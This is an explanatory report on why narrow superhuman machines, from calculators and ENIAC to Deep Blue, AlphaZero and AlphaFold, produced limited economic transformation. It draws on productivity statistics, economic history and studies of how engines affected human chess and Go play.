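# Why Narrow Superhuman Systems Produced Limited Economic and Scientific Transformation

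## What do "superhuman" and "transformative" mean here?

Narrow superhuman systems are machines that do one task, or a small family of tasks, better than any person. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than anyone can. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence more accurately than the best scientists do.

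Over the same decades, the American economy grew at about its old pace. A graph in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) compares US income per person since 1870 with a line that rises 2% a year. Income fell below the line in the Great Depression and recovered during the Second World War, but the line fits well over the full 150 years. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the essay that the post discusses, that someone with a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s but is not 100 million times more productive.

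The steady line is weaker evidence than it looks that computers had little effect, because growth might have slowed without them. If so, they had a large effect that a graph of actual income could not show. But there was no visible acceleration in growth, which many people expect AI to cause.

### Superhuman at what, and against whom

A system is superhuman at a task if it does that task better than the best human under stated conditions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) asks which tasks and which humans such a claim refers to, and points out that the human standard moves. People with better tools and schooling can do more. For example, a calculator outperforms an accountant at arithmetic only if the accountant doesn't have one.

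So the comparison has to specify which tools people and machines may use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving both the same instructions, response format and access to outside tools. Its human baseline is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is a far lower standard than the best human alive.

Whether a system is superhuman can depend on the conditions. A chess program that wins every game from the normal starting position, for example, may not win from a worse one. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, has a chess rating of about 3500, against about 2500 for a human grandmaster. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) assume that playing without a pawn lowers a rating by about 200 points, and calculate that AlphaZero without its queen would drop to roughly 1500. The grandmaster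 should then win easily. The figure is a rough guess, because they report no such match and they apply a rule about single pawns to the strongest piece on the board.

The choice of task is just as open. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that whoever makes the claim also picks the set of tasks, and can widen or narrow it afterwards. For example, nobody has shown that AlphaFold's superhuman ability to predict protein structures extends to biology as a whole.

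### Performance and generality

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, keep two things apart that people often run together. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their subject: an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.) Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. Above the lowest levels, they compare the system with adults who already have the skill, so a writing program competes with people who can read and write. The scale for narrow systems looks like this:

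| Level | Standard | Narrow examples in Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | The voice assistants Siri and Alexa |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly; the image generator DALL-E 2 |
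| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue; DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold; AlphaZero; the chess program Stockfish |

Morris and colleagues describe these placements as approximate because no standard set of tests exists. Some of them don't fit well with the examples above. Calculators are at the lowest level, "No AI", and Deep Blue is one level below superhuman, although it beat the world champion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which borrows from the same scheme, nevertheless presents Deep Blue as an early example of superhuman performance on a single task.

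The puzzle remains whether or not a calculator counts as AI, because it clearly outperforms the best human at arithmetic either way. In chess, Deep Blue was perhaps a borderline case in 1997, but Stockfish and AlphaZero are clearly superhuman.

"Narrow" is also imprecise. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines narrow AI as AI trained for a specific task or family of tasks and unable to transfer what it has learned to others. That covers both Deep Blue and AlphaZero, but *AI as IA* (2025) notes that Deep Blue is narrower, since AlphaZero also mastered Go and shogi. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, therefore use several levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to Morris and colleagues allowing only two values, narrow and general.

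For economic purposes, a system counts as narrow if it has to be rebuilt before it can do other work. Today's large AI models are not narrow in this sense, because one model writes code, proves theorems and drafts letters. Genewein and colleagues regard current models as superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to count as AGI. Evidence about these models is therefore evidence about systems between narrow AI and AGI.

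Morris and colleagues grade systems on what they can do, whether or not anyone uses them, because requiring use would bring in legal and social hurdles that are not technical. They admit that a system can perform below its grade in practice. For example, they rate DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, since most users find it hard to write prompts that get its best pictures. A system's economic effect therefore can't be inferred from a Level 5 rating alone.

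### Transformative AI is a claim about effects

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition is based on the AI's effect, a system could lack many human abilities and still qualify.

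Open Philanthropy later complained that most readers underrated the size of the effect, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had accustomed them to something much smaller. Its note charts six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than the changes associated with the Black Death, both world wars, and what people call the second and third industrial revolutions.

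Karnofsky saw that his definition left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed one, which a system can meet in any of several ways. One is to do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that accounted for more than half of the world's wages in 2016. This condition concerns ability and price rather than effect. He thought a system that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the broad one too, but that neither strictly implied the other. The history of narrow systems bears on whether a system with the ability also has the effect.

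Other definitions mostly follow the first pattern. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, collected four. Three refer to effects, such as radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, and only one refers to ability (AI that goes beyond a narrow task but stops short of superintelligence). They found all four vague and proposed three grades of their own:

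- Narrowly transformative AI could change one domain in a way that nobody can practically reverse, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- Transformative AI could do the same across most important aspects of life, with a pervasive rise in productivity. Their comparison is with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which most industries use and which lead to further inventions.
- Radically transformative AI could shift the basic measures of human progress as far as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

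Karnofsky's term matches the top grade, and this report uses "transformative" in that sense from here on. The lower grades are still useful because they can describe a machine that remakes one field but leaves the rest of the economy mostly unchanged.

The definitions don't rule out a narrow system reaching the top grade alone, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear case of a single technology that did. Clusters of technologies, together with other changes in society, seem to have produced the great transitions. Karnofsky was more open to the possibility. He could imagine AI that was transformative despite beating people in only a few domains, for instance by reading the scientific literature, forming hypotheses and designing experiments. Whether a narrow system would be transformative depends largely on which domains it covers.

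A growth rate is a more precise test. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient, defines transformative AI by its observed economic impact. Its baseline is 3% a year, a rate that trend growth in output per person has never exceeded in the world's leading economy. Income doubles in about 35 years at 2% growth, 23 years at 3% and roughly seven at 10%. Anyone can check a growth threshold against national accounts, but it misses changes that barely affect output, such as a new kind of surveillance state.

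A capability milestone is an event that shows what a system can do, such as a machine beating the world chess champion, while an impact milestone is a change in the world, such as annual growth passing 10%. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* makes the same distinction when it contrasts transformative AI with AGI and superintelligence, which refer to capabilities. Whether forecasters should treat the two kinds of milestone separately depends on how closely impact follows from capability.

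### Some economics, in a bakery

A **task** is a step that someone must carry out to make a product, such as kneading dough to make bread. Kneaded dough has little value without an oven, so the oven is a **complementary input** to kneading. In other trades, the complementary input may be data, skill, laboratory work or a permit.

Suppose a bakery's oven bakes 40 loaves an hour and its bakers knead dough for 45. A machine that kneads enough for 4,000 would not increase sales, because the oven is the **bottleneck**, the slow step that limits total output. Economists also call this a weak link. Jones gives the example of research in which computers invert matrices (a standard operation on tables of numbers) very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

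Bottlenecks can also occur between industries. An article in The Gradient describes an imaginary economy that produces only essays and buildings, in which AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't speed up construction. Total output might only double, because essays can't replace buildings. Construction becomes relatively more expensive and takes up a larger share of spending. The figures are invented, and the result depends on how readily people accept more of one good in place of another, but the article points to a similar pattern in real prices. Televisions and food became cheap, while health care and education took a growing share of income.

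**Total factor productivity** (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a bakery doubles its staff and equipment and makes twice as much bread, its TFP has not changed. If it rearranges the kitchen and the same staff make 5% more loaves with the same equipment, its TFP has risen by 5%. Economists look for the effect of a new technology in TFP because extra workers and machines cannot explain a rise in it.

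Rearranging the kitchen has a **level effect**, meaning that output rises once and then grows at the same rate as before. A **growth effect** would be a bakery finding improvements faster every year from then on. The two are hard to tell apart at first. If an income of 100 grows at 2% a year, a one-time gain of 10% brings it to about 134 after ten years, and so does a permanent rise in the growth rate from 2% to 3%. After fifty years, the one-time gain has led to about 296 and the faster growth to about 438. A level effect that takes ten years to arrive also looks like faster growth while it lasts, since it adds almost one percentage point to growth each year. A good decade after a new machine appears therefore doesn't prove that growth has permanently sped up.

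### Why a superhuman machine may change little

The simplest reason a narrow superhuman system has limited economic effect is that its task is a small part of the whole. If kneading makes up 3% of a bakery's costs, a perfect kneading machine that costs nothing saves 3%. The machine could be worth more if it let the bakery sell something it could not make before, which is why Karnofsky's scientific examples are harder to dismiss than a faster calculator.

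In other cases the task matters, but other inputs are missing, such as a large enough oven or a permit. The Gradient mentions London Underground train drivers, who earn close to twice the national median wage although the technology to at least partly replace them has existed for decades. Improving that technology would not help much there.

The effect may also be delayed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that factories first used electricity only to replace steam power and redesigned production around it later, and that British growth per person never exceeded 1% a year in the 1700s, despite the steam engine. They cite both cases as reasons to expect AI to start slowly. The cases also give sceptics reason for caution, because an observer in 1790 who judged steam by the growth figures would have badly underrated it.

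These explanations lead to different predictions. If the task is small, the gain should stay small over time. If an input is missing, output should jump once someone supplies it. If the effect is merely slow, gains should keep building even after the machine stops improving. The last two overlap, because much of the delay is the time people need to build the missing inputs. A system's age helps distinguish the explanations. Machines have outdone people at arithmetic for about eighty years and at chess for almost thirty, but AlphaFold's lead is only about six years old, so delay is a much more plausible explanation for AlphaFold than for the calculator.

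## What happened to the economy when machines overtook people at arithmetic?

Before the 1940s, the word "computer" usually meant a person who did calculations for a living. Grier's *When Computers Were Human* follows the occupation over about 200 years, starting with three French astronomers who computed the orbit of Halley's comet for its 1758 return. Their estimate was off by just over a month, according to The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book. Later computers worked for observatories, telephone companies, financial institutions and armies.

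The largest American group of human computers before the Second World War was the Mathematical Tables Project, which a Depression-era relief agency set up in New York in 1938. It had nearly 450 staff at its peak, according to Rankin's *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project*. Most of them did not understand division, Grier said in an interview for Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2005). The project therefore had separate groups for adding, subtracting and multiplying, and a tiny one for long division. Its mathematical director, Gertrude Blanch, broke large calculations into steps that people with basic skills could do side by side.

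Arithmetic was easy to hand over to a machine because managers had already separated it from the harder work of deciding what to calculate and how. That work stayed with people like Blanch.

The US Army's firing tables show how large the machines' lead became. Gunners used the tables to aim for a given range, wind and air temperature, and the Army had to calculate many trajectories to produce them. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *ENIAC World Wide Web*, the Army's computing group had only a handful of civilian employees just before World War II. Wartime demand was soon more than this group could handle, so the Army recruited women with mathematical training to help.

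According to the American Physical Society, a skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to calculate one 60-second trajectory. The differential analyzer, an older analogue machine, needed 15 minutes. ENIAC, the electronic computer that the Army unveiled in 1946, needed 30 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *ENIAC, the world's first general-purpose digital computer, turns 80 years old today* (2026) puts the human time at 12 hours with a calculator, while Smithsonian magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026) puts it at 30 to 40 hours by hand. Across these estimates, ENIAC was roughly 1,400 to 4,800 times as fast as a person. The 30 seconds exclude the time operators spent setting switches and moving cables beforehand.

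Machines overtook people at arithmetic gradually. In 1909, the Burroughs company reported that a clerk with one of its adding machines was six times as fast as a clerk without one, though it had a commercial interest in the claim. But in 1946, a champion abacus user from the Japanese postal ministry beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan. The abacus user took 75 seconds on average to add 50 numbers, and the calculator operator took 120.

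Human computers lost their work gradually. IBM began selling its 701 computer in 1952, and The Christian Science Monitor reports that machines did nearly all large-scale calculation by the 1960s. Smithsonian magazine reports that teams of human computers remained common until the 1980s because there weren't enough machines. Both may be right, since one machine could do more arithmetic than thousands of people, so machines could do most of the calculation while many offices still had none.

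Some of the human computers became programmers. Six women from the Army's group ran ENIAC, and Dorothy Vaughan, who had led a group of computers at what became NASA, became an expert in the programming language Fortran. Others didn't have this option. Around 1970, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory replaced the job title "computer" with "engineer" and began to require an engineering degree from new staff. The end of the occupation mattered a great deal to the people in it, but it can't have changed national output much if the largest group in the country had only 450 members.

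### A trillionfold gain

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated how far machines have come since manual calculation. His unit is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He then collected the speed and cost of 253 devices and linked them in a chain:

- For the earliest machines, he compared the time they took to add, since most could do little else.
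- For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, he used formulas that also account for things like memory and the length of the numbers a machine handles.
- For later computers, he used standard tests made up of practical jobs, such as compressing files and playing chess.

One of the formulas, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, shows the idea:

Computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

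The top line approximates how much information the machine handles in each operation. The bottom line is the average time per operation, assuming a typical job has seven additions for every multiplication.

Between 1850 and 2006, computing power rose by a factor of about 2 trillion. The cost of a calculation fell by a factor of 7 trillion after inflation and 73 trillion relative to wages.

Small errors could build up along such a chain, so Nordhaus checked it directly. A colleague had a personal computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times by the index. The figures before 1945 are much less certain, and estimates for the same machine differ by up to a factor of three, but that hardly matters when the total gain is in the trillions.

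Almost all of the gain in computing performance came after 1945. Mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk, and performance had improved by only about 3% a year, probably close to the average for the whole economy. After 1945, performance improved by an average of 45% a year.

Nordhaus warned against reading these numbers as gains in welfare. The contribution of better computers to economic growth is roughly their rate of improvement multiplied by their share of all capital. Almost nobody owned a computer when ENIAC gained its enormous lead over human computers. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000, so the same rate of improvement would have added about 23 times as much to growth in 2000 as in 1945.

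### Calculators and computers had different effects

By 1920, manufacturers had produced about 910,000 calculating machines, compared with fewer than 1,000 in existence in the early 1870s. The machines only did arithmetic, but they sped up bookkeeping and made it less tedious. Nordhaus estimates that their share of capital in 1900 was a twentieth of their share in 1945, which puts the 1900 share at about 0.005%. Even a very good return on such a small investment would not show up in national growth.

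A programmable computer can switch to a different task when someone gives it new instructions. ENIAC was an early and awkward example, because it could not store a program and its operators had to rewire it for each new task. When the War Department (1946) announced ENIAC, it already expected the machine to "revolutionize the mathematics of engineering" and change industrial design. Later machines could store their programs, and people used them to send messages, control equipment, track stock and produce images from medical scans. This made the computer a general-purpose technology rather than a narrow system.

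Machines were already far better than people at arithmetic in the 1940s, and passing the human level had no special economic importance. Everything a computer does is arithmetic underneath, but its later uses depended on a further fall in the cost of calculation. Nobody could have edited photographs at 1950s prices. These uses also depended on complementary inputs, such as software, storage, screens and networks, which account for most of the price of a computer. In late 2005, for example, Nordhaus found a $218 processor inside a Dell computer that cost $809.

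### The productivity record

The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", which became known as the Solow paradox. American productivity had grown quickly after the war, but Reed College's *Case of the Day* explains that growth slowed after about 1973 and stayed slow for about two decades, even though firms seemed to be using electronics everywhere.

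Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, covers the longer record of output per hour of work. The averages are roughly:

| Period | Annual growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% |

The revival in productivity growth after 1995 is the best evidence that computers eventually had a large effect. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel (2000) found that annual productivity growth rose by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s, and credited information technology with about two-thirds of that rise. Using growth accounting, they multiplied the growth in firms' stock of computers, software and communications equipment by the share of income it earned, then added the efficiency gains in the industries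 that made computers and chips. In *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2008) confirmed that information technology was central from 1995 to 2000, but found that it played a smaller role after that.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that TFP in computer and electronics manufacturing grew by 12.8% a year between 1987 and 2017, while TFP in American private business overall has grown by 1.2% a year since 1950. An industry that improves this fast can raise the national average even if other industries don't change how they work. Some of the productivity growth credited to computers in the 1990s came from making them rather than using them.

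The revival was also temporary. Output per hour grew 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, which left it about 14% higher than if it had kept growing at the earlier rate of 1.5%. If information technology accounted for two-thirds of the speedup throughout, which is a generous assumption given what Jorgenson and his colleagues found, it raised output per hour by about 9%. This excludes whatever computers contributed during the slow years. The gain is valuable, but it looks like a one-time rise in the level of output per hour rather than a lasting increase in its growth rate.

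Progress in computing doesn't by itself explain when productivity slumped and recovered. The number of transistors on a logic chip grew by 34% a year between 1971 and 2000, according to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, and that period includes most of the productivity slump. Nordhaus finds that 1985 to 1995 was one of the two fastest decades for computing since the war, yet productivity only picked up as that decade ended.

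### Why the gains might have come late

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David cited electricity as a precedent. Power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts connected the shaft to each machine. Owners had to place machines where the shaft could reach them, often on several floors, and keep the whole system turning even if only a few machines were in use. At first, many owners just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, which saved some power but didn't change how people worked.

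The bigger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But it rarely made sense to tear down a sound factory to do this, and few engineers knew how to design the new kind. It took until around 1920 for electric motors to provide about half of factory power. Manufacturing productivity then grew much faster in the 1920s, and David statistically linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

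*AI and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) makes the same argument about computers, that they took decades to affect output because firms had to reorganise to benefit. A comparison in Nordhaus supports this. In the half-century after its introduction, electricity became about 6% cheaper a year relative to wages, while computing power became 47% cheaper a year in the six decades after the war. Yet Jones estimates that each took about 50 years to change the economy. If technical progress had been the main constraint, computers should have changed it much sooner.

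Two cases are a small sample, though, and the length of the delay depends on the starting date. The revival began 49 years after ENIAC but only 24 years after the first microprocessor.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson add in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that reorganisation can at first make productivity look worse than it is. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and the firm moves ten of them to redesign its stock system around computers. Output falls to 90 units. Statisticians count all 100 workers as an input but don't count the new system as an output, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The next year, all 100 workers return to their usual jobs and the new system helps them produce 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 22%, which overstates the improvement because statisticians don't count the system as an input either. On a graph, measured productivity dips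 and then climbs in a J shape.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that, after adjusting for this hidden investment in computer hardware and software, American TFP was 15.9% higher by the end of 2017 than the official figures showed. They inferred the investment from firms' stock market value, so the estimate is reliable only if share prices reflected that investment accurately. If it's roughly right, computers had a considerably larger effect than the official figures suggest, but an extra 15.9% over several decades is still much too small to amount to a sharp change in the growth rate.

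Delay explains the slow years before 1995 well because the missing inputs did arrive, including better software, networks and people who knew how to use them. It explains the years after 2004 less well, because the gains should have kept building, especially since computers were still getting cheaper.

### Computing's shrinking share of income

One reason for the later slowdown may be that cheaper computing had become less valuable. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, the share of American private business income that goes to computers, meaning the return their owners earn on them, rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. Jones gave lower figures in his 2025 talk, but they follow the same pattern, rising from 2.5% to 3.1% of GDP and then falling to about 2%.

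The share fell because the price of computing dropped faster than its use grew. For example, if the price halves and firms buy 60% more computing, they spend 20% less on it. Firms would have bought much more if computing could easily replace their staff, buildings and vehicles. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the falling share as evidence of weak links elsewhere in the economy.

Computers can contribute a lot in total even if their share of income is small, because income shares reflect the value of having slightly more of something, not the value of having it at all. Households spend little on tap water, for example, but would pay far more rather than go without it. The decline in the share does suggest that further improvements in computing add less than they used to. By Nordhaus's rule of thumb, a fall from 4.3% to 3.0% means that the same rate of improvement adds about 30% less to growth.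 That is too little to fully explain why growth in output per hour fell by more than half after 2004.

The brief rise in the late 1990s coincided with the productivity revival. One possible explanation is that firms were finding new uses for computers and so spent more on them, while later machines mostly did existing jobs more cheaply. But the dot-com boom also brought speculative investment, and some of the extra spending may have had little to do with useful new tasks.

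Jones and Tonetti have broader evidence that new uses matter more than better performance at old ones. They estimate that American TFP growth from 1950 to 2023 would have been 87% lower if machines had kept improving but firms had used them only for tasks already automated by 1950. The estimate covers all machinery, not just computers, and they used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to determine which tasks had been automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". The exact figure therefore deserves little weight, but the general result fits the case of arithmetic, since a bookkeeper whose calculator became a thousand times faster would still have to enter the numbers and decide what to do with them.

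The calculator is a good example of a narrow superhuman machine with a limited effect. Offices had hundreds of thousands of adding machines by 1920, and no obvious missing input held them back, so delay doesn't convincingly explain why the effect was limited. The computer better fits the idea of a large effect after decades, if "large" means adding perhaps a tenth or somewhat more to output rather than repeating the industrial revolution.

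Conversable Economist asks whether someone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become would have predicted another half-century of 2% growth. They could easily have predicted something much more dramatic. To do better, they would have needed to know how many other tasks computers would take over and how long firms would take to reorganise around computers.

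## What did chess and Go programs change outside the games?

A program that only plays chess has no obvious use in an office, unlike an adding machine, which helped with bookkeeping. It could still affect the wider world if people learned from it or if engineers applied its methods to other problems.

### Why Deep Blue could only play chess

Deep Blue looked several moves ahead, scored each resulting position, and chose the move that led to the best score if the opponent also played well. It used scores because no chess program can work out every possible game to the end.

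*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a machine built by connecting 480 special chess chips to an IBM computer. The computer searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched the last few. In the 1997 match, Deep Blue examined an average of 126 million positions a second.

Deep Blue's chips scored each position on over 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king and whether any pieces were trapped. The team added some of these features to fix problems from the 1996 match, in which Kasparov beat an earlier version. The team spent most of the time before the rematch designing, testing and adjusting the scoring.

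The chess knowledge in Deep Blue's chips was of no use outside chess. The chips generated moves with an 8-by-8 grid of circuits, which Campbell and colleagues call a silicon chessboard. They could change how much each feature of a position counted, but they couldn't add a new feature without making new chips. The IBM computer could do other work, but it could already do that before anyone attached the chips. IBM dismantled Deep Blue after the match, and one of its two racks went to a museum, according to Chess.com's *Deep Blue (Chess Computer)*.

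### What AlphaZero needed

Hand-written scoring didn't work well for Go, because nobody could write down what makes a Go position good. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that programs had to learn this instead. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started from records of human games, while its successor AlphaZero used none.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero only the rules. It began with random play and improved by repeating four steps:

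1. A neural network, which is a program with a large set of adjustable numbers, estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win.
2. A search uses these estimates to try out the most promising continuations, then picks a move.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and scores the result as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the search's choices and to the actual result.

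Training tries to reduce this quantity:

Error = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result and v is the network's prediction of it. If the network predicts 0.6 and the player loses, the first term is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56. If the network had predicted −0.9, it would be only 0.01. The second term is large when the network's move probabilities, p, differ from those of the search, π. The last term discourages extreme values of the network's adjustable numbers, θ.

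AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, although it needed 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none. It examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search towards better moves.

The same method worked for chess, shogi and Go with almost no changes, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game. The copy that plays chess can't play Go, so each is still a narrow system.

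The method also relied on conditions that board games meet unusually well. The rules specify exactly which moves are legal and what each one does, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly and play millions of practice games without risk or delay. The result of each game is also unambiguous.

Most economic work doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose a baker is deciding whether to open a second shop. She has no complete list of moves, since she could also raise her prices, supply restaurants or do something nobody has thought of. She can't open the shop a million times, and a simulation would depend on guesses about her customers and rivals. Even a few years later, she may not know whether the shop did well because of her decision or because a competitor closed.

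Some valuable work is more like a game in that a computer can check the result in seconds, such as by testing a piece of software or verifying a formal proof. This is one reason AI later advanced so quickly in coding and mathematics. Narrow game-playing methods should be most useful where answers are similarly easy to check.

### What players learned from the machines

Commercial chess computers gave players an opponent that was always available. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) measured how much this helped by comparing players in Western Europe and the Soviet Union between 1970 and 2000. Western shops began selling chess computers in 1977, but Soviet players had almost no access to them until 1989. If the computers helped, Western players should have pulled ahead between 1977 and 1989 and then lost their advantage.

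In a sample of over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games, Gaessler and Piezunka found that access to chess computers raised a player's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, by about 11 points. That made a player about 3% more likely to beat a previously equal opponent. The estimate includes players who lived in Western Europe but never used a chess computer, so the effect on users was probably larger.

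Practicing against the machines mainly helped players who were weaker than the best one on sale, and it helped more in countries with fewer tournaments, where human opponents were harder to find. But players with access to the machines also became worse at exploiting opponents' blunders, probably because the machines rarely made any.

Western Europe and the Soviet Union differed in many other ways, so Gaessler and Piezunka looked for more specific evidence. Early chess computers gave better practice to people playing White. Western players improved more with White than with Black, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

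The change in Go was more sudden. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used the Go program KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's best move. The quality of play had barely changed for 66 years, but it rose clearly after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs.

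After AlphaGo, players also departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, these new moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index, after adjusting for factors such as the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, they scored only about 0.09 points lower.

Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of the players' improvement. Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from the program's first choice. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by then almost every game had reached a position that nobody had seen before.

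A natural experiment in the Korean army supports the claim that the programs caused the improvement, which a before-and-after comparison can't prove. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) report in *Computers and chess masters* that Go players without access to the new programs during their service did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

### Elite chess improved more gradually

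*Life cycle patterns of cognitive performance over the long run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) compared each move in more than 24,000 professional chess games with an engine's choice. The games were played between 1890 and 2014 and involved world champions and their opponents, according to *Better than our predecessors* (2020), a press release from LMU, Sunde's university in Munich. Players born later chose the best move more often than earlier players had at the same age.

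Strittmatter and colleagues suggest that digital training may have given younger players more experience. Digital training can't explain the whole trend, because much of the period came before anyone could buy a chess computer.

Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million moves from games played between 1985 and 2021 by the world's top 20 players, top juniors and top seniors. The top 20 improved fairly steadily, without a sudden jump. Their share of best moves rose by only about 2% between the mid-1990s and 2010, whereas Strittmatter and colleagues had found a rise of over 8% among champions and their opponents. Juniors, however, improved sharply around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet were spreading.

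AlphaZero and the engines that copied its approach had no clear effect on how well the best chess players played. Magnus Carlsen, the world champion from 2013 until 2023, called AlphaZero his "hero" and changed his style, but his moves in 2018 and 2019 were slightly less accurate than at his peak in the early 2010s. The quality of elite play fell in 2020 and 2021, and Bilalić and colleagues suggest that shorter time limits and playing online from home during the pandemic may have contributed.

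This difference from Go makes sense because chess engines that anyone could buy had already caught up with the best humans between 2002 and 2006, so players had less to learn from a slightly stronger engine. Go professionals had no superhuman program to learn from, then gained several within about a year.

The internet also spread chess knowledge beyond the traditional chess countries. Carlsen grew up in Norway, which had little chess history, but he could study games and find opponents online. Between 1991 and 2002, the record age for becoming a grandmaster fell from 15 years and 4 months to 12 years and 7 months. Bilalić and colleagues credit engines, home computers and the internet, and it's hard to separate their effects.

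### Why people still watch weaker players

Stockfish now has an Elo rating of over 3550, about 700 points above Carlsen's. Bilalić and colleagues calculate that Carlsen would have to play about 1,000 games to have a chance of winning one.

Magnus Carlsen still has an audience because chess fans want to watch a contest between people. They care who wins and how the players cope with pressure, and a stronger machine doesn't provide that. Human tournaments and chess websites treat secret help from an engine as cheating, although it leads to better moves.

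This makes chess poor evidence that workers are safe from superhuman machines. People who buy bread or pay for a tax return usually care about the result rather than who produced it. If a machine did either job better and more cheaply, most customers would probably switch.

Chess computers were popular for a while. According to Gaessler and Piezunka, worldwide sales rose from about 300,000 machines in 1979 to 1.4 million in 1981, and companies' annual revenue first passed $100 million in 1982. At the time, $100 million was about 0.003% of American GDP.

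### What happened to teams of humans and engines

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult an engine. People called these teams of player and engine "centaurs". They seemed a hopeful model for other work, with the machine calculating and the human supplying judgement.

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared how the same players performed in ordinary tournaments, centaur (human-plus-engine) tournaments and tournaments between engines. They found that traditional chess skill no longer gave players an advantage once everyone had an engine.

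The size of the engines' lead helps explain this. A human partner improves a centaur team only by overruling the engine when it is wrong. When engines and grandmasters were about equally strong, the human could do this fairly often. Someone rated 700 points below the engine will usually make the move worse by overruling it. Top players still rely on engines to prepare for games, but must play the games without them.

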